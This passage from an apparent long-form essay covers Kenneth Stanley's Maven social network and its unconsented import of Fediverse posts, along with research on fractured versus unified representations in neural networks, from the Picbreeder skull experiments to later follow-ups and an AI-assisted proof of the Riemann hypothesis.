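In 2022 he also worried about human creativity. He thought image generators could help people express ideas they lacked the skill to draw, but could also drive out the artists whose work the generators were trained on. If people stopped taking photographs because AI pictures were free, he said, the generators would run out of new images to train on, and their pictures of offices would eventually look as dated as stock photos from the 1970s do now. He wanted his next project to keep people at the centre.

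### Maven

That project was a company, which he first announced publicly in the same interview. Readers of his book had been telling him how they tried to bring more serendipity into their lives, and he wanted to build a system to help them. He presented the result, Maven, on Machine Learning Street Talk in February 2024. The show's notes describe it as a "serendipity network" and a social network "without the popularity contest".

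Maven had no likes or follower counts, and no algorithm that promoted provocative posts to win attention, according to ZDNET's *Anxiety-free social media?*. An AI model tagged each post and identified how it related to others, so the system could show it to users who followed a matching interest.

Maven put two parts of Stanley's theory into practice. A count of likes is a measure of progress, and people who chase it learn to write whatever earned likes before, so Maven removed the count. Stanley also sees stepping stones as shared, since people get many of theirs from others. On Maven, an odd remark by an unknown user could reach someone who could use it, much as a stranger's alien face had reached Stanley on Picbreeder.

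Picbreeder's visitors chose for themselves, but on Maven a model determined which posts a user saw first. The model had to calculate something to order the posts, even though Stanley holds that no score can capture what is interesting. Matching posts to interests that people already have may also work against serendipity, since Stanley's own discovery on Picbreeder came from an interest that changed along the way. According to the podcast's notes, he and Scarfe discussed the philosophy and technology in great detail, but the notes do not list Scarfe's questions.

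Maven soon got into trouble for copying posts from other social networks. *Maven Imported 1.12 Million Fediverse Posts* reports an investigation by Liaizon Wakest, who found that the company had copied posts from Mastodon without anyone's consent. Mastodon is part of the Fediverse, a group of social networks on independently run servers that exchange posts. Some posts also came from Bluesky, another social network, through a service that connects it to the Fediverse. Maven then ran its AI tagging on the imported posts. The people who wrote them had not chosen to use Maven, so the number of posts on the site did not show that its design attracted users.

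Maven had raised $2 million from investors including Ev Williams, a former chief executive of Twitter. Stanley later moved to Lila Sciences, and it is unclear how Maven fared. A fair test of its central idea would have compared how often its users and those of an ordinary network found something valuable they had not been looking for.

Stanley's later comments to Lux Capital show how hard it is for any company to work without objectives. A start-up may be more willing to take a strange risk, he said, but it faces short-term pressure because it has no successful business to protect it. A large company can afford a research laboratory, and needs one as a defence against newcomers with radically different ideas. But when money is short, managers ask how the laboratory will pay for itself. They may still say they support basic research, while the staff respond to whatever earns bonuses and promotions.

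He didn't think a generous billionaire would solve this either, since a new institution would still struggle to attract the best people. He wanted more experiments with the institutions themselves. The National Science Foundation, which had once refused to fund Picbreeder, has no profits to protect, so he suggested that it try different ways of deciding who gets money.

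## 2025: how a network reaches its answer

When Stanley returned to Machine Learning Street Talk in July 2025, he discussed Picbreeder again, this time focusing on the networks that drew the pictures rather than on how people found them. The occasion was a position paper from that May, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). Its first author, Akarsh Kumar, is a doctoral student at MIT, and Stanley and Lehman were co-authors.

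The paper is about representation, the way a network's internal parts encode what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues use the term "representational optimism" for the belief that these encodings improve by themselves as developers add data and computing power. They suspect that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a fractured entangled representation. A network with this kind of representation stores one concept in several unconnected places and mixes separate concepts, so that changing a person's hair colour in a picture might also change the trees behind them. A unified factored representation stores each concept once and lets it vary independently. The paper compares the fractured kind to spaghetti code and the unified kind to clean, modular software.

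The evidence came before the hypothesis. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Stanley recalled that he and Lehman had once trained ordinary networks to copy Picbreeder images to see what would happen. They were struck by how messy the networks were inside but published nothing about it for years.

### Two networks, one skull

The paper compares three Picbreeder images, a skull, a butterfly and an apple. For the skull, the experiment went like this:

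1. Rewrite the evolved network as a standard layered network that computes exactly the same picture. The evolved network's irregular wiring did not suit stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which got stuck in all three attempts to use it.
2. Take the same layered design, give it random weights and train it with SGD to reproduce the skull. SGD made 100,000 small adjustments, each meant to reduce the average squared error over a grid of 256 by 256 pixels.
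3. Draw what every internal neuron computes. This is possible because the network's input is a position in the picture, so each neuron has a value at every point.
4. Change one weight at a time, by larger and larger amounts, and redraw the skull.

The two networks produce skulls that look the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The trained network's intermediate images are irregular, and the two sides of the face match only in the final output.

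Changing single weights makes the difference easier to see. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. Stanley told Rutt that a change in the trained network might dent one cheek or remove an eye. In the evolved network for the apple, one weight swings the stem around without changing the fruit, whereas in the trained network a weight that changes the apple's size also alters the stem.

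Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they printed, but they also published every sweep for all three images. They also checked whether the trained network would look orderly if they examined combinations of neurons. Regrouping the neurons' activity statistically made it look only slightly more orderly, and varying random combinations of weights still ruined the skull. The same fault appeared in networks built from ReLUs, a more common type of neuron. The difference is therefore hard to dismiss for these three pictures, though its cause is much less certain.

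### How symmetry was locked in

Budd and Scarfe quote Stanley's explanation from the podcast that the people who bred the skull's ancestors "were not thinking about skulls". Somebody picked a symmetric shape because they liked it, and symmetry was then "locked into the representation", so everyone who continued from that picture was searching among symmetric objects. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, followed by something like a face and later by the skull.

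A single neuron is enough to do this. One of the functions available in Picbreeder was a bell curve:

Gaussian(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

Here x is the horizontal position, with zero in the middle of the picture. Because the formula squares x, the points x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 both give about 0.56. A later neuron that receives horizontal position only through this value has the same output at mirrored points, so whatever it adds will appear on both sides. A mouth or a pair of eyes built from this value needs no separate mechanism to make it symmetric.

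The network trained with SGD had no such history. SGD trained it directly to reproduce the finished skull, and the error score did not reward using the same computation to draw both sides.

Kumar added a second mechanism in the full interview. If one version of the skull is spaghetti and another is modular, the modular one will produce better offspring, and its descendants will take over after a few generations. This favours evolvability, which is how readily small changes to a design produce useful new ones, although nobody on Picbreeder was deliberately selecting for it.

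The July episode has a chapter called "Reinterpreting Evolution". Stanley told Rutt that natural evolution has no single final objective, and that this is partly why DNA is so well organised. He is right that evolution was not aiming at any particular animal, but the lack of a final goal cannot fully explain DNA's organisation. Natural selection still optimises locally, by favouring organisms that leave more offspring, and it produces many clumsy designs as well as elegant ones.

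### Would scale repair it?

Stanley called the trained skull an "impostor underneath the hood". The picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so Kumar and colleagues treat it as a small-scale analogue of everything a language model might say. By this analogy, a model could answer every question correctly and still understand poorly what it was talking about.

The July episode has a chapter on challenging the "Bitter Lesson", the argument from a 2019 essay by computer scientist Richard Sutton that general methods using ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Kumar and colleagues accept that scale improves performance, but question whether the representation improves too. They looked for pairs of tasks that should need the same skill, and tried most pairs three times.

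| System | Succeeded at | Failed at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | Adding up pencils, pens and erasers | Adding up chickens, ducks and geese |
| GPT-4o | Replacing every other number in a list | Replacing every other word in a sentence |
| GPT-4o's image generator | Drawing a man's hand with an extra thumb | Drawing an ape's hand with an extra thumb |

A single mechanism that works less reliably on unfamiliar material could also produce these failures, so they suggest, but don't show, that the model has two separate mechanisms. GPT-4 could also count the animals. Kumar and colleagues say this might mean that the model had unified its arithmetic, or merely that it had seen more examples and was still fractured inside. That caution is fair, but the test is lopsided if failures count as evidence of fracture and successes don't count against it.

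Their better evidence comes from looking inside networks. Researchers trained one to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it learned to keep track of the board. Others then found that it did so partly with many narrow rules, where a person would use one rule for the whole board. One of the narrow rules applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 were occupied.

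Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning may be the cause. A child learns arithmetic first and ignores calculus until ready for it, but a language model is trained on both at once. The model needs some arithmetic to make progress on calculus, so it may develop a makeshift version for calculus and another for physics. If it then learned a better method of arithmetic in one subject, that method would not carry over to the other.

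Stanley expects this to limit creativity and make further learning more expensive. He suggested to Rutt that the enormous cost of training today's models might be a symptom, but acknowledged that learning so much might simply be that expensive.

The July episode ends with recommendations for AI research. When Rutt asked Stanley what he would do with $200 million, Stanley had no method for producing a unified factored representation, but he suggested trying several things, including evolutionary methods, training without a final objective, networks that grow over time, and regularisation, which adds a penalty to steer training towards simpler solutions. He guessed that more than one would work, because otherwise evolution would have needed extraordinary luck to give people good representations.

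### The pushback

Stanley conceded to Rutt that the networks in the experiment have dozens or hundreds of connections, while language models have billions. He also conceded that he had no proof that large models have the same fault, did not know how badly they might have it, and had no agreed way to measure it. Measuring how far a network can be compressed would detect some of the duplication, but would not show whether the right things had been kept separate. He still thought the pictures were clear enough to justify raising the alarm.

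Some critics had suggested that the tangle might be a good way to organise knowledge that people don't yet understand. Stanley found this implausible, because engineers and biologists both find modular designs easier to change. The weight sweeps support his view in the case of varying a skull. They don't measure how much a language model loses by being tangled, because nobody has an untangled one for comparison.

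Budd and Scarfe admire the paper but say its comparison "wasn't exactly fair", because a network that has to draw only one picture can memorise it and doesn't need to learn what skulls in general are like. They point out that image generators trained on more pictures than they can memorise do learn interesting representations. Kumar and colleagues themselves propose training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it discovers symmetry.

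The comparison also changes several things at once. The evolved networks started small, had no fixed target and were selected by people, and any of these differences might explain the result. Human selection is especially problematic because people also judge whether a change to the pictures is meaningful. In an older experiment, Stanley and Brian Woolley used Picbreeder's own algorithm, NEAT, to evolve networks towards finished Picbreeder images, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target contributes to the problem even without SGD, though a larger network is not necessarily more tangled.

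The July episode includes a discussion, labelled "Steakhouse", that Scarfe and Duggar recorded after the interview, without Stanley. Its chapters cover critiques of the paper, alternatives to it, the paradox of open-ended search and "a sober view on AI risk". Stanley discussed risk that year on the programme Doom Debates, where he and the host, Liron Shapira, argued over Stanley's claim that a superintelligent AI would not be guided by goals. If he is right, people have less reason to fear a machine that single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal, but his 2022 warning about the surprises of novelty-seeking algorithms still applies.

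### What later experiments found

Ordinary tests cannot expose an impostor, because it gives the right answers. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues in terms of cause and effect that two networks can look identical to an observer and still differ when someone intervenes. One useful intervention is to teach the network something new.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this. Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of networks to lose old knowledge when they learn new things. Their simplest example is the V-shaped function y = |x|. A tidy network can compute it as

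y = k × [ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)]

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and k is 1. Suppose training shows the network only the right half of the V and asks for a slope of 1.2. Raising k to 1.2 makes both halves steeper, and lowering it again restores both. A network that stores the halves separately has no such shared control, and repeated training on the right can corrupt the left.

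Lehman and Stanley put networks through this cycle many times and measured the error on the half left out of training. Hand-built tidy networks forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch, and Picbreeder's networks had a similar advantage with images. But training can break even a tidy network if the new slope is too far from the old one or the new data are not symmetric. The results are good evidence that representation affects forgetting in small networks, though the conditions were chosen to suit the tidy ones.

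*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human choosers with AI models that interpret images. The network behind one skull they bred was much less fractured than the SGD version, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as a mouth that opens. One skull is a small sample, and models trained on human pictures and text may reflect some human taste, but the result suggests that people need not be present to breed a less fractured network.

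Other work suggests that SGD can do better too. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds solutions built from reusable parts when a network's depth and connection density fall within a narrow range. The 2025 experiment used dense networks, which may partly explain SGD's poor result.

The most important follow-up is by Stanley's group at Lila Sciences. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, to compress and reconstruct the internal activity of the first. They trained the first network both to get its task right and to keep its activity easy to compress. When it learned to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, its inner pictures reflected the butterfly's structure much better than those of a conventionally trained network.

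They also tried the method on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, using a problem with a clear score. The transformer had to learn division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. Networks often memorise the training examples of such problems early and learn the general rule much later, a delayed jump known as grokking. In one ordinary run, the transformer memorised its examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to master the rest.

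With the organizer, the typical run needed about one-twelfth as many steps. Both versions used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small and is known to speed up grokking. Without weight decay, the organizer cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. These figures include only the transformer's steps, not the extra computation needed to train the organizer.

This is encouraging for the hypothesis, since a method designed to tidy representations also made a network generalise sooner. It fits less well with Stanley's case against objectives. The 2025 paper had suggested that open-ended search might be necessary, but Sheppard and colleagues got tidier networks by giving gradient descent one more thing to minimise. They now think the right regularisation may be enough. The method also relies on compression, which Stanley had told Rutt was not the full explanation.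 Its effects on large language models are not yet known.

### From the skull to new mathematics

In their January 2026 essay, Budd and Scarfe describe reading the 2025 paper as a breakthrough, and think it explains creativity more deeply than Stanley's book did. Stanley warns in the book that having an objective may stop people from reaching their goal. In the skull experiment, both networks reach the goal, and how they reached it determines what they can do next. Budd and Scarfe conclude that a creative system has to understand the history of the ideas it uses. They think current AI lacks this understanding, and that people often credit the machine with judgment that an expert user supplied.

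Kumar returned to the importance of the path in his October 2026 episode. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes, he contrasted statistical intelligence with intelligence based on regularities. He also rejected the idea that evolution is just random search, arguing that selection keeps partial solutions, so a search can keep making progress even if only about 1% of mutations are useful.

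Most of that episode was about ASAL, a method for searching through artificial worlds. It runs a simulation and uses an AI model in place of a human observer to interpret what happened, as in the automated Picbreeder. Kumar's team applied it to 262,144 variants of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many neighbours they have. They found that the most interesting variants clustered in one small region.

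By then AI was also producing results that bear on Stanley's claim about creativity. In 2025 he had asked Rutt where all the new mathematics was, if models could win medals at the Mathematical Olympiad. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

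This counts against the prediction that fracture would hold AI back at the frontier. Kumar and colleagues expected fracture to be worst there, because training data are scarce, and to show up as clumsiness with new material. Budd and Scarfe could reply that Alpöge supplied the judgment. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the approach at first but that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. A person still chose the problem.

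The proof is weak evidence of how Claude represents mathematics. A badly organised network might succeed by trying many ideas and discarding those that fail, particularly when a computer can check the steps. Claude may equally represent number theory far more tidily than the skull network represented skulls. The proof's length is not a measure of the network either. The first version ran to 17 million lines, and a later one, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ran to 76,000.

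Researchers could get closer to an answer by teaching a model a new technique using problems from only one branch of mathematics, then checking whether it applies the technique in another branch where the same idea works. If the model does arithmetic for calculus and arithmetic for physics in separate places, as Kumar and colleagues fear, it should fail to apply the technique in the second branch.
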